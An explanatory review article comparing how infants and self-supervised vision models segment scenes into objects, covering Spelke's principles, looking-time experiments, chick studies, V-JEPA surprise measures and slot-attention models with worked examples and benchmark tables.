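# How infants and self-supervised vision models divide a scene into objects

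## What it means to pick out an object, and how infants and models are asked

Object perception is the process of turning a continuous spread of light into separate things, such as cups, tables and hands, and keeping track of them as they move. Developmental psychologists study how it begins in infants, who don't yet have names for what they see. Computer scientists study something comparable in vision models, programs that learn from images or video, often without labels for the contents. The two fields share much of their vocabulary and some of their tests.

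Suppose someone lowers a cardboard box over a cup on a saucer, waits a few seconds, and lifts it to reveal a cup on a saucer. Before the box comes down, a viewer has to work out where the cup ends and the saucer begins, although the two touch and may be made of the same white china. This is segmentation, which means dividing an image or scene into regions that each count as one thing. Object individuation means establishing how many distinct objects the scene contains. The question of numerical identity is whether the cup revealed when the box is lifted is the same one that was covered or an exact look-alike.

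A viewer can count objects without knowing their identity over time. For example, they may see two cups on a table but not know which of them was there a minute ago. Over a longer event, though, the count depends on identity. When a cup goes behind the box on the left and a cup comes out on the right, the event may contain only one cup if they are the same, but contains at least two if they are different. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, divides the viewer's problem along similar lines: finding the boundary between touching objects, perceiving the full shape of a partly covered object, and recognizing that an object persists after it moves out of sight.

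### Sortals and object files

The question "How many?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what to count. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) give the example of a pack of cards, which holds fifty-two cards, four suits or billions of molecules. The logician Gottlob Frege had used a similar example in 1884. A sortal is a concept, such as "card", "dog" or "cup", that determines what counts as one instance and when something is still the same instance. Identity therefore also depends on a sortal. A butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar it came from, but not the same caterpillar. Xu and Carey borrow another example, of a car in a crusher, from the philosopher Eli Hirsch. One could follow the metal along an unbroken path through space and time, but at some point there is no longer a car, only a lump.

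Counting objects and identifying them over time can require different knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sortals*, a person can often count physical things just by knowing that things in entirely separate places at the same moment are distinct, but this doesn't help them tell which is which the next day. Identity can also be clear when the count isn't. The philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so the concept "crown" lets us say whether this is the same crown as before, but not how many crowns the Pope is wearing.

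An infant may well lack the concept "cup", but Xu and Carey think the infant could still count by a more general one, "physical object". They treat a bounded physical object as a sortal whose criteria are place and path: one object cannot be in two places at once, two cannot fill the same space, and an object travels along a continuous route. Many philosophers refuse to call "object" a sortal, partly because the top half of a cup and its handle also seem to be objects, so the count would never end. Michael Ayers accepts that people count whole bodies and not their parts, but he still withholds the word "sortal" because "physical object" leaves out what a thing essentially is. Part of this disagreement is over the word. For comparing infants with models, the important question is whether they count things by location and path or by kind.

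Psychologists also use a notion that needs no sortal, the object file, which is a temporary mental record that follows one object by its location and collects its features. *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) credits the idea to Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who set it out in 1992. Someone who notices a movement at the edge of the table opens a file for "that thing there", and only later adds that it is white, and then that it is a cup. *The temporal window of individuation limits visual capacity* (Wutz and Melcher, 2014) describes such a record as a placeholder that later processing fills with content. On this account, individuation means selecting some features from a crowded scene, binding them into one unit and separating that unit from its neighbours. All of this can happen before the viewer recognises anything.

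Researchers disagree about what object files can track. A popular view is that they track cohesive, bounded, three-dimensional bodies. Green (2018), in *What do object files pick out?*, argues for a more permissive view, that they track whatever units the ordinary rules of perceptual grouping pick out. If Green is right, evidence that someone is tracking a unit does not show that they take it to be a solid body.

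### Asking infants

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look. In the habituation method, an experimenter shows an infant the same display over repeated trials, and looking time falls. Each trial typically runs until the infant has looked away for a second or two. The experimenter usually changes the display once average looking time over three successive trials has dropped to half the average of the first three (Aslin, 2007, *What's in a look?*). If the infant then looks longer than they would have without the change, they have distinguished the new display from the old one.

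The method can also show how an infant perceived the first display. Suppose a block hides the middle of a stick, leaving only its ends visible. After habituation, the experimenter removes the block and presents, in turn, one whole stick and two short pieces with a gap between them. An infant who perceived one stick continuing behind the block should find the two pieces a bigger change, while an infant who registered only the visible surfaces should find the whole stick a bigger change, because its middle wasn't among them.

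Longer looking at the two pieces would prove little on its own, because infants might like gaps or prefer two things to one. Researchers therefore show the same test displays to a baseline group that has not been habituated, or has been habituated to something unrelated, and the difference between the groups is the evidence. Suppose the habituated infants look at the pieces for 12 seconds and at the whole stick for 8. If the baseline infants look at each for 8 seconds, habituation to the half-hidden stick has made infants look longer at the pieces. If the baseline infants also look for 12 and 8 seconds, habituation has made no difference. Xu and Carey take their baseline from the same infants they later test, by first showing each infant one cup or two with nothing beforehand to suggest which it would be. These early trials also let the infant see that either number can turn up.

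Equal looking is even harder to interpret. Aslin points out that an infant may tell two displays apart but have no preference between them.

The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation, but it relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations, rather than at events that are merely new. In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) trace the method to a design that Renée Baillargeon and colleagues published in 1985. Infants first watched a screen swing backwards through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they had habituated to it. An experimenter then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box were not there.

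In this design, a preference for novelty and a violated expectation should have opposite effects on looking time. Infants had already watched the full swing many times, so those drawn to a new motion should look longer at the short one. Those who expect the box to still be there and stop the screen should look longer at the full swing. However, Aslin warns that infants sometimes look longer at the more familiar display, even after they have reached the habituation threshold, and they might look longer at the full swing for that reason alone. The experiment therefore needs a control condition in which the box sits beside the screen's path. The same two swings occur, but neither is impossible, so any extra looking caused by the violation should disappear.

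Another kind of control keeps the events the same but gives infants an explanation for them. In one design, a tall toy rabbit appears to pass behind a screen without showing in the screen's high window. Infants in the control group first see that there are two rabbits, one on each side of the screen, so neither has to cross the window. If infants look longer at the event because they can't explain it, the control group should not look longer.

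"Surprise" in this literature means that the infant has detected a failed expectation, not that it shows a surprised expression, which infants in these experiments rarely do. The expectation can also be wrong. Margoni and colleagues stress that an infant with a mistaken rule about, say, how much support a box needs should look longer at an ordinary event that breaks the rule.

### Asking models

Researchers can measure how far off a video model's predictions are, since it has no gaze to time. Most of the models in this comparison are self-supervised, which means that engineers train them on unlabelled images or video to predict or match parts of their own input. Typically, the training program blanks out part of a clip, the model fills it in, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

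Such a model first cuts each frame into small square patches and turns every patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Some models predict the missing pixels. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, predicts the missing embeddings instead, which lets it ignore unpredictable fine detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) trains a version that takes frames of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into patches of 16 by 16, giving 14 × 14 = 196 patches per frame. It handles frames in pairs, so eight frames come to 4 × 196 = 784 units to predict.

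*Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018) proposed treating a model's surprise as developmental psychologists treat looking time. The measure there was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another, in this case what the model expected before a frame arrived and what it settled on afterwards. More recent work mostly uses plain prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give V-JEPA some frames as context, have it predict the embeddings of the frames to come, and then compute the embeddings of the frames that do come. The distance between the two is the surprise. A test uses pairs of videos that match except for one impossible event, and the score for a pair is

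S = E(impossible) − E(possible),

where E is the average prediction error over a video. If S is positive, the model passes on that pair. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

The model tests need a baseline too. An impossible video might differ from its possible partner in some trivial way, such as containing more movement, and this alone could raise the model's error. Garrido and colleagues therefore run the same videos through untrained networks, whose internal numbers are random. Only the amount by which a trained model outscores these networks can count as learned.

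The parallel with looking time is not exact. Researchers choose how many frames of context a model gets, and both Garrido and colleagues and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) report accuracy at whichever length worked best, so the figures are best-case results. Averaging the error over all units can also mislead. Suppose the violation covers 10 of the 784 units, and the error on each of those is 0.5 higher in the impossible video, which adds 5 to the total. If the error on each of the other 774 units is 0.01 lower, the total drops by 7.74, and the model fails the pair although it responded in the right place. A model can just as easily pass because of something in a far corner of the picture. Xu and Cai therefore mark where and when the violation becomes visible and compute the score for those patches as well as for the whole video.

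Prediction error can indicate that an event was unexpected, but it doesn't show where a cup's outline is, so researchers need other tools for that. One is optical flow, the displacement of each image point from one frame to the next. When a hand slides a saucer with a cup on it to the left, the points on both shift by about the same amount while the table's points stay still, which is a strong clue to which points belong together. Some researchers apply this idea to still pictures through virtual pokes, in which they tell a model that one point moves and check which other points it predicts will move.

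A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. If a probe can predict from two embeddings whether their patches come from the same object, the model contains that information but might not use it.

Researchers score a region that a model has marked by comparing it with one that a person has drawn. They compute intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match gives 1. The score depends on what the person counted as one object. Suppose the cup covers 1,000 pixels and the visible part of the saucer another 600, and the model marks both as a single region. If the person outlined only the cup, the overlap is 1,000 pixels and the total area is 1,600, so the IoU is 0.625. The same region would score 1 if the person had drawn one outline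 around both.

### Where the units come from

Some researchers, including Spelke in infant research, hold that object units come from structure present before learning, such as principles about how bodies move or, in a network, slots that its designers reserve for objects. Others, including Garrido and colleagues, argue that a general system without built-in objects can acquire expectations about them by learning to predict what it will see. Still others doubt that longer looking or prediction error shows that an infant or a model represents objects at all, and Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychology should abandon the violation-of-expectation method.

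## The view that infants start with principles about how bodies move

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued since the early 1980s that infants find objects by applying a few unlearned rules about how solid things move. On this view, an infant who doesn't know what a cup is can still pick one out because its surfaces stay joined and move together when a hand lifts it.

Spelke contrasted this view with two older ones. Gestalt psychologists held that perception tends towards the simplest and most regular arrangement, so viewers group surfaces that match in colour, line up at the edges, form a neat shape or move together. Empiricists such as George Berkeley and Hermann von Helmholtz held that infants at first see only patches of surface, and learn which patches belong together by handling things.

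### Four principles, then three

In 1990 Spelke proposed that infants first perceive a layout of surfaces, with their distances and movements, and then divide it into objects according to four principles:

- Cohesion: two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them.
- Boundedness: two surface points lie on different objects only if no such path links them.
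- Rigidity: viewers take objects to be moving rigidly if the scene allows it, so they see two surfaces with different rigid motions as two bodies, not as one body that bends in the middle.
- No action at a distance: viewers take separated objects to be moving independently if the scene allows it, so they see two surfaces that move in step as connected, unless they can detect a gap.

Together, the principles of cohesion and boundedness treat things as one object if they are connected and as separate objects if they are not. A cup and the saucer it sits on therefore count as one object until someone lifts the cup. Spelke accepted this kind of consequence. The principles cannot separate a horse from its rider while the two move together, or determine whether the visible parts of a motionless, half-hidden thing belong to one object. The viewer has to settle these cases by recognizing particular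 kinds of object, though the principles limit the possible answers. For example, a viewer who follows them will not group the horse's moving leg with the ground beneath it.

*Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) gives three principles, each made up of two constraints. Cohesion combines connectedness and boundedness, which had been separate. Contact keeps the rule against action at a distance and adds its converse, that bodies affect each other when they touch. Continuity means that an object follows one connected path (continuity in the narrow sense) and does not pass through other objects (solidity). Rigidity has no counterpart in the new list.

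The 1990 paper had already derived continuity from the other principles. If the points of an object must stay connected for as long as someone watches, they must also exist for that long, and if each point moves continuously, so does the object. Solidity follows from boundedness. Two objects cannot share a surface point, because no boundary can run between a point and itself. If a viewer also represents at most one surface point at each place, two objects cannot occupy the same place. Both derivations need an extra assumption about how people perceive surfaces, and the evidence Spelke cites for these assumptions comes from adults.

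### The rod and the block

The best-known evidence comes from Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*. They showed infants of about four months a black rod, 53 centimetres long, with a block hiding its middle. The rod slid from side to side, never far enough to reveal the hidden part. Once an infant had habituated, they removed the block and showed, in turn, a whole rod and a broken one with a 10-centimetre gap in the middle. Both moved as the first rod had.

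When the infants first saw the broken rod, they looked 32.2 seconds longer than on the last habituation trial. For the whole rod, the increase was 0.6 seconds. A baseline group, habituated to a display in which only the top of the rod moved, showed increases of 7.9 seconds for the broken rod and 8.2 seconds for the whole one. So the first group seems to have seen one rod continuing behind the block, although for half of them it was actually two aligned pieces moving together.

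Further experiments varied what moved and what the hidden thing looked like. The table gives the increase in looking at each test figure, measured in the same way.

| Display during habituation | Whole figure (seconds) | Broken figure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves, block still | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Triangle and block both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
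| Block moves, rod still | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod and irregular shape move together, block still | 5.4 | 19.6 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the Gestalt account. A black rod was visible above the block and a red, speckled, irregular polygon below it, with no edges in line, yet infants looked longer when the two turned out to be separate. They showed no sign of seeing a still triangle's parts as joined, even though a triangle is about as simple and regular as a figure can be.

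Infants who had seen the still rod looked equally long at the whole and broken rods, but they may have done so because they had ignored the rod and watched only the block. Kellman and Spelke therefore repeated the test with shorter pieces, which left a gap larger than the block had covered. This time infants looked longer at the pieces, so they had noticed the visible parts of the rod. Other infants, habituated to a whole or a broken rod in front of the block, could tell the two apart. Infants probably knew that the still rod continued behind the block but had no definite impression of how, just as an adult looking at a closed box has no definite impression of what is inside.

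Ten university students who rated the same displays saw the still rod and the still triangle as each being connected. They also saw the moving rod and polygon as connected, but gave that display the lowest rating of any they took to be a single object. Adults use motion and form together, while the infants responded to motion alone.

The groups were small, usually sixteen infants, and the preference for the broken rod was concentrated in the first pair of test trials and gone in the second. Still, later work extended the finding in ways that would be unlikely if it were due to chance. In one experiment that Spelke describes, four-month-olds watched the half-hidden rod from a chair that swung back and forth. When the rod was still, its image slid across the infant's eye, and infants remained undecided about whether it was one rod. When the rod moved along with the chair, its image hardly shifted,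 yet infants saw one rod. They were responding to the rod's movement through space. Optical flow, the displacement measure used with video models, records movement in the image, which these infants discounted.

An experiment on touch gave a similar result. Four-month-olds held a ring in each hand under a cloth that hid them. For some infants a rigid link joined the rings, and for others each ring moved freely. The infants never felt the space between the rings, but afterwards those who had held linked rings looked longer at a picture of separate rings, and the other group looked longer at joined ones. Spelke concludes that a single process probably serves both senses, though two processes with the same limits would also fit the data.

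### Where one object ends and another begins

Other studies test whether infants can find a visible boundary between objects, rather than a hidden connection as in the rod experiments. According to Spelke, three-month-olds treat two touching, motionless objects as one even when the objects differ in colour, texture and shape. Piaget had noticed something similar in his son Laurent. At about six months, Laurent would reach for a small thing dangling in the air, but when Piaget put a matchbox on a book, Laurent reached for the book. When the book tilted one day and the matchbox began to slide, Laurent grabbed the matchbox.

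Laurent may simply have liked moving things. *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy* (von Hofsten and Spelke, 1985) reports six experiments designed to test this. The researchers placed a small box in front of a larger one, within reach of five-month-olds, and covered both boxes and the background in the same speckled pattern. Infants of this age tend to reach for the nearest object and grasp it by its outer edges, so they should reach for the small box if they see two objects, and for the edges of the large box, or both boxes at once, if they see only one.

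When the boxes touched and nothing moved, 35 per cent of the infants' contacts were with the small box alone. A gap in depth between the boxes raised this to 55 per cent. When the boxes touched but only the small one moved, it was 61 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when they moved together.

In the most telling experiment, the small box stayed still throughout. It received 35 per cent of the infants' contacts when only the background moved, and 54 per cent when the large box moved with the background. The share rose for all eight infants. Infants who were merely attracted to motion would have reached for the large box.

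One result fits the principles less well. When the boxes were separated in depth but moved together against the background, infants reached for them as a unit. They may have grouped anything that moved together, or they may have taken the boxes to be connected out of sight, since the small box hid part of the space behind it. Von Hofsten, Spelke and Kestenbaum (1989), in *Object Perception in Infancy*, put one box above the other with a visible gap of two centimetres, and infants reached for them as two objects even when they moved together. This is expected if infants treat shared motion as evidence of a possible connection, which a visible gap rules out.

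Infants come to use appearance to tell objects apart, but slowly. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993), in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, built figures from stacked foam discs. Some had one colour and a smooth outline, and others changed abruptly in colour and shape halfway up. Adults saw the uniform figures as one object and the two-part figures as two. Infants watched a figure standing still, and then a hand lifted its top, raising either the whole figure or only the upper half.

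Three-month-olds who had seen a two-part figure spent 58 per cent of their looking time on the outcome in which it broke apart, compared with about 42 per cent in a baseline group that saw only the outcomes. The abrupt change in colour and shape had not led them to expect a break. For uniform figures the share was 51 per cent, which is evidence that infants expected the figure to stay whole only because the baseline group looked longer at the intact figure. At five and nine months, infants looked relatively longer when a uniform figure broke than when a two-part one did, but the difference was reliable only when the two ages were pooled. Spelke and colleagues suggest that children come to use such cues gradually, as they learn to recognize more kinds of object.

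### Things that split, bend or pour

If infants look for connected bodies, they should have trouble with things that do not hold together. In *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*, Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002) tested eight-month-olds with three materials: a rigid, sand-coated cone that looked exactly like a heap of sand when still; a soft, cloth-covered lump that held together but changed shape; and real sand poured from a cup.

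An experimenter lowered or poured one item in full view and hid it behind a screen, then added a second item out of sight. When the screen was removed, infants saw either two items or, impossibly, one. One version used a single wide screen to hide both places, and the other used a separate screen for each. The table shows how much the infants' preference for the single item increased from baseline trials. A positive number means they looked relatively longer at the impossible outcome.

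| Material | One screen (seconds) | Two screens (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid object | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Flexible object | −1.1 | +3.1 |
| Sand | −0.3 | −2.2 |

Infants kept count of the rigid objects, although with two screens the effect fell just short of statistical significance. They lost count of the flexible objects behind a single screen, perhaps because two soft lumps might merge into one, but succeeded when separate screens kept the lumps apart. With sand, they failed with one screen or two. Infants can therefore keep count of objects that bend, at least in some conditions, which fits a list of principles that doesn't include rigidity. They seem to have a more basic difficulty with things that don't hold together.

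The sand-coated cone also counts against the possibility that infants look longer at one item simply because it matches what they saw before the screen went up. A heap of sand and a sand-coated cone look the same at rest, so a preference for the familiar picture should have appeared with both.

An experiment by Chiang and Wynn, described by Huntley-Fenner and colleagues, shows the same thing with solid objects. Eight-month-olds could keep track of pyramids made of blocks if the pyramids stayed whole. They lost track if they first saw an experimenter take each pyramid apart into five pieces and put it back together, even though the pyramid that went behind the screen looked the same as before. *Factors influencing infants' ability to update object representations in memory* (Moher and Feigenson, 2013) reports that infants of 10 to 12 months who watch someone put one cracker in a bucket and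 two in another usually go to the bucket with two. But Cheries, in *Some surprising limits on infants' persisting object representations*, found that even splitting an object in half interferes with infants' ability to keep track of it. The same constraint affects adults, but less strongly.

Infants do attend to sand and water. *Infants make quantity discriminations for substances* reports that infants noticed a fourfold change in the size of a poured pile. Only girls noticed a twofold change, a sex difference that needs to be replicated before other work relies on it. According to Hespos (2025), in *A world of things and stuff*, infants expect liquids to pour and sand to accumulate by five months of age. Infants can therefore have expectations about a material without being able to keep count of portions of it.

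### Could the principles be learned?

So far the evidence shows that infants behave in accordance with the principles by three to five months. Spelke makes the stronger claim that infants do not learn these principles, and the main support for this claim is an argument about what learning requires.

An infant who watches a cup slide off a table can learn that unsupported objects fall only by taking the cup that lost its support to be the same thing as the cup that fell, and a different thing from the table. Otherwise, Spelke argues, the infant could learn only that after something loses support, something falls and something stays put. So a learner must be able to pick out objects before learning how they behave. But infants pick out objects with the same principles that they use to reason about them, so they would need the principles to find the examples from which to learn those principles.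 Spelke concludes that the principles must come from maturation, or that experience triggers them without shaping them.

The premise that infants must find objects before they can learn about them is open to doubt. In Spelke's own example, an infant who perceives no objects could still learn regularities between events. It is an open question whether the infant could learn to find objects from enough of these regularities. *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization* (2025) describes one way this might happen. The parts of an object, such as a tiger's stripes, claws and growl, tend to turn up close together in time, so a learner could use timing as a first, fallible clue to what belongs together. Sand is another problem for the premise, because if five-month-olds have learned how sand behaves, they did so without principles that pick it out as a countable thing. A defender of the argument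 would have to say that infants are also born with expectations about substances, or that they find substances by some other means.

The second premise, that perceiving and reasoning rest on the same principles, is well supported by the foam-disc experiment, in which three-month-olds took a figure to be one body and also responded when it came apart. But what infants see also depends on conditions that have little to do with how bodies move. *The development of contour processing* notes that infants see a half-hidden object as whole more readily behind a narrow block than behind a wide one. The rule that things moving together are connected does not predict this difference. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2016), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, propose instead that young infants need several perceptual cues at once to see an object as persisting, and need fewer a few months later. Spelke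 could reply that a wide block only makes it harder to see that the two ends are moving together. The rule would then still hold, but it would explain less of what infants do at any given age.

Even if both premises are true, they don't justify the whole conclusion. A learner needs some way of grouping surfaces at the start, but not necessarily every principle on the list. Spelke uses this reasoning to explain how infants acquire the Gestalt cues. Infants first pick out some bodies by their motion, notice that these bodies tend to have even colours and smooth edges, and can then use colour and edges when nothing moves. They might learn solidity, or the effects of contact, in the same way, by watching the bodies they had picked out by motion.

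Spelke also has an argument that does not depend on these premises. If experience taught infants about objects, they should learn the most obvious regularities first. Infants see things fall all day, but they get little evidence that objects exist continuously, because objects leave view whenever the eyes move. Yet in Spelke's experiments infants responded when an object seemed to have passed through a barrier, and did not respond when a rolling object ended up somewhere that violated inertia. She also found no early grasp of gravity. Her explanation is that evolution may have favoured knowledge of what is always true. Continuity has no exceptions among everyday objects, whereas cups on tables do not fall and rolling balls get stopped. But a learner that weighted a pattern's reliability more than its frequency would also acquire continuity first. Researchers can now test that possibility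 directly by training models on video recorded from a child's point of view.

### Newborns and chicks

The rod experiments alone cannot show that the principles are unlearned, because four-month-olds have already had four months of visual experience. Newborns are a better test. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* describes experiments in which Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns either a large or a small cube at various distances. They then showed both cubes together, placed so that their images on the eye were the same size. The newborns looked more at the cube whose real size was new to them, so vision is already three-dimensional to some degree at birth. Spelke's account requires this because its principles apply to surfaces in space.

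However, when Slater and colleagues showed newborns the moving rod and block in 1990, the newborns afterwards looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two pieces. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues made the partly hidden rod jump between positions instead of gliding, and newborns then looked longer at the broken rod. The 1990 result may therefore reflect how poorly newborns see smooth motion. It does not refute Spelke, who allows for maturation, but the change over the first months of life could be due to either maturation or learning, and researchers cannot raise a human infant without objects to find out which.

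A chick can live alone from hatching in a chamber where researchers control everything it sees. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that newborn primates, rats and pigeons, by contrast, need a caregiver, which is itself an object they can learn from.

Some results favour unlearned abilities. Newly hatched chicks become attached to whatever they first live with, and Regolin and Vallortigara used this to attach chicks to a red triangle. *Thinking chickens* reports that the chicks then chose a partly covered triangle over one with a piece missing, so they seem to have filled in the hidden part. However, they had already seen the whole triangle, so they may have been matching a familiar shape, which Spelke's principles do not cover.

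*First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (2024) takes its title from the old philosophical question of whether a person born blind, on gaining sight, would recognize by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Chicks spent 24 hours in darkness with either smooth or bumpy objects and then saw both kinds for the first time. Of the 103 chicks, 72 made a choice, and their choices showed that they recognized what they had touched. The finding makes Spelke's reading of the ring experiments more plausible, because the chicks had no experience of seeing and touching together that could have linked the two senses. However, it concerns texture, not where one object ends and the next begins.

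Other results suggest that experience matters. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), each chick grew up with a single virtual object, either a solid-looking one or a line drawing. Chicks learned to recognize the objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. Whatever abilities chicks hatch with, they also need the right kind of visual input to learn to recognize objects. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) uses the same control over what chicks see to compare them with artificial networks, whose training data researchers can also specify in full.

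## The view that a network needs reserved places for objects

An ordinary vision network represents a scene as one long list of numbers, with information about every object mixed across all of them. It may detect white, blue, a cup and a saucer without registering that the cup is the white one. Some engineers therefore design the network, before training, to represent the whole scene through a fixed number of separate vectors, called slots. This is the closest engineering counterpart to Spelke's claim that infants start out with a way of finding objects, but it assumes much less, because the network still has to learn what to put in the slots.

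### How Slot Attention works

Most current slot models descend from the design published in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). An encoder turns each patch of the image into an embedding. The slots start as random draws from a single distribution, so none is reserved for cups or for the left half of the picture, and any slot can come to represent anything. For this reason, Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files.

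The network then goes through four steps, usually three times over:

1. It computes a score for every pairing of a slot with a patch. The score is high when a vector derived from the slot matches one derived from the patch.
2. For each patch, it converts the slots' scores into weights that add up to 1. If slot j has score M_ij for patch i, its weight is exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), where the sum runs over all the slots.
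3. For each slot, it averages the contents of all the patches, counting each patch in proportion to the slot's weight for it.
4. A small learned network combines this average with the slot's old value to produce its new value.

Slots "compete" only in the sense that the weights for each patch add up to 1 (step 2), so one slot can gain weight on a patch only if others lose it. Most attention networks instead normalise across patches, so one slot's weights do not depend on any other's. Performance fell markedly when Locatello and colleagues tried this.

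One round can be worked by hand. Suppose there are two slots, A and B, and three patches, which show a white cup, a slightly duller saucer and a black table. Brightness, on a scale from 0 to 10, stands in for the whole embedding.

| Patch | Brightness | Score for A | Score for B | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Saucer | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
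| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Slot A's weight for the cup is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88. Dividing slot A's three weights by their total, 1.5, gives shares of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. Its average brightness is about 0.59 × 10 + 0.33 × 8 + 0.08 × 0 ≈ 8.5, and the same calculation gives 3.5 for slot B. If the slots take on these values, and similar brightness gives higher scores, slot A will have the larger weight for the saucer in the next round. The cup and saucer end up in the same slot because both are pale.

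The procedure resembles k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts points into groups around their averages, but its learned parts matter. When Locatello and colleagues removed them, leaving something close to k-means, the score on their main test fell from 98.8 to 75.5.

During training, a decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask marking the pixels that slot accounts for. The decoder blends the pictures according to the masks, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original image. The network gets no labels showing where the objects are. But each slot has limited capacity, and one plain block is probably easier to describe with it than halves of two different blocks.

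The scores use the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures whether pairs of pixels grouped together in the true division are also grouped together in the model's. Chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 100. The 98.8 was for computer-generated scenes of up to six simple solids. The same network also handled scenes of up to ten solids when it had eleven slots instead of the seven used in training.

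In the robot study *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026), seven slots share the 196 patches of a camera image showing a simulated arm, a cube and a table. In one example, the largest slot took 122 patches, covering the table, and left 74 for the other six. Some of those slots covered the cube, the arm and the marker for the cube's destination, and the rest covered more background.

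### From simple shapes to photographs and video

Reconstructing pixels works well when each object has a plain surface. Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complex textures and backgrounds. Most later methods change what the slots have to predict.

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021) introduced SAVi, which carries slots from one frame to the next so that each slot can stay with the same object. After each frame, a predictor computes the slots' starting values for the next. SAVi learns to predict optical flow instead of colour, so one slot can account for a white cup and a blue saucer that move together. *SAVi++* (2022) extends the model by adding depth as a second prediction target.

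DINOSAUR, which Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues published in 2023, made slots usable on photographs. Its slots rebuild the embeddings of DINO, a self-supervised image network, instead of the pixels. DINO tends to give similar embeddings to patches that show the same kind of thing, so a dog's brown ear and white paw may get similar embeddings. A later method, SPOT, trains one copy of the network, then uses the regions it finds to train a second copy. *MUFASA*, by Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026), lets slots use several of DINO's layers instead of only the last.

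The table shows the scores Bock and colleagues report for each method. For each true object, they find the model's region with the highest IoU, then average these IoUs across objects. A perfect score is 100. PASCAL VOC has photographs with one or a few prominent objects, COCO has more crowded everyday scenes, and MOVi-C has artificial scenes built from scans of real objects.

| Method | PASCAL VOC | COCO | MOVi-C |
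|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 24.6 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 31.6 | 42.4 |
| SPOT | 48.1 | 34.7 | 47.0 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 51.3 | 34.8 | 49.2 |

Changing the target from pixels to embeddings brought by far the largest gain. Even so, the best score on COCO is low, below what a model would get for treating the cup and saucer as one object.

For video, VideoSAUR (2023) combined the two ideas. It uses its slots to predict how similar each patch's embedding is to those in a later frame, which roughly indicates where the patch's contents have moved. SlotContrast (2025) trains each slot to stay similar over time and differ from the other slots. A slot model divides each frame twice, once when it assigns patches to slots and once when its decoder rebuilds the scene. The first division has sharp edges but stray specks, and the second is smooth but blurred. SSync, the method in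 Moon and Heo's *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), trains each division on the other's more reliable areas. The ARI in their comparison ignores the background, and YouTube-VIS consists of real footage.

| Method | MOVi-C, ARI | MOVi-C, overlap | YouTube-VIS, ARI | YouTube-VIS, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi | 22.2 | 13.6 | – | – |
| VideoSAUR | 64.8 | 38.9 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
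| SlotContrast | 69.3 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| SSync | 79.4 | 39.5 | 42.6 | 38.7 |

The two measures can rank models differently. On MOVi-C, SlotContrast scores higher than VideoSAUR on ARI but lower on overlap. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) leave this version of ARI out of the main results of *When Slots Compete* because it favours models that divide a scene too coarsely. Overlap is the more reliable measure of whether a region fits an object.

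### Too many slots, and slots that follow appearance

The designer of a slot model has to choose the number of slots before the model sees a scene. If there are more slots than objects, several slots may split one object between them, because two slots can often reconstruct a complex object more accurately than one. Moon and Heo trained SlotContrast on MOVi-C with 7, 11 and 15 slots, and its adjusted Rand index (ARI) fell from 74.9 to 69.3 to 61.8.

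Several recent methods address this problem. Chatzisavvas and colleagues measure how much the regions of two slots overlap, merge the pair that overlaps most, and repeat until no pair exceeds a threshold. The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted toward the one that covered more of the image. Adding this step to DINOSAUR raised its overlap score on PASCAL VOC from 44.0 to 47.8. Switching off the surplus slots without merging them made almost no difference on a related score, so the gain seems to come from combining their contents.

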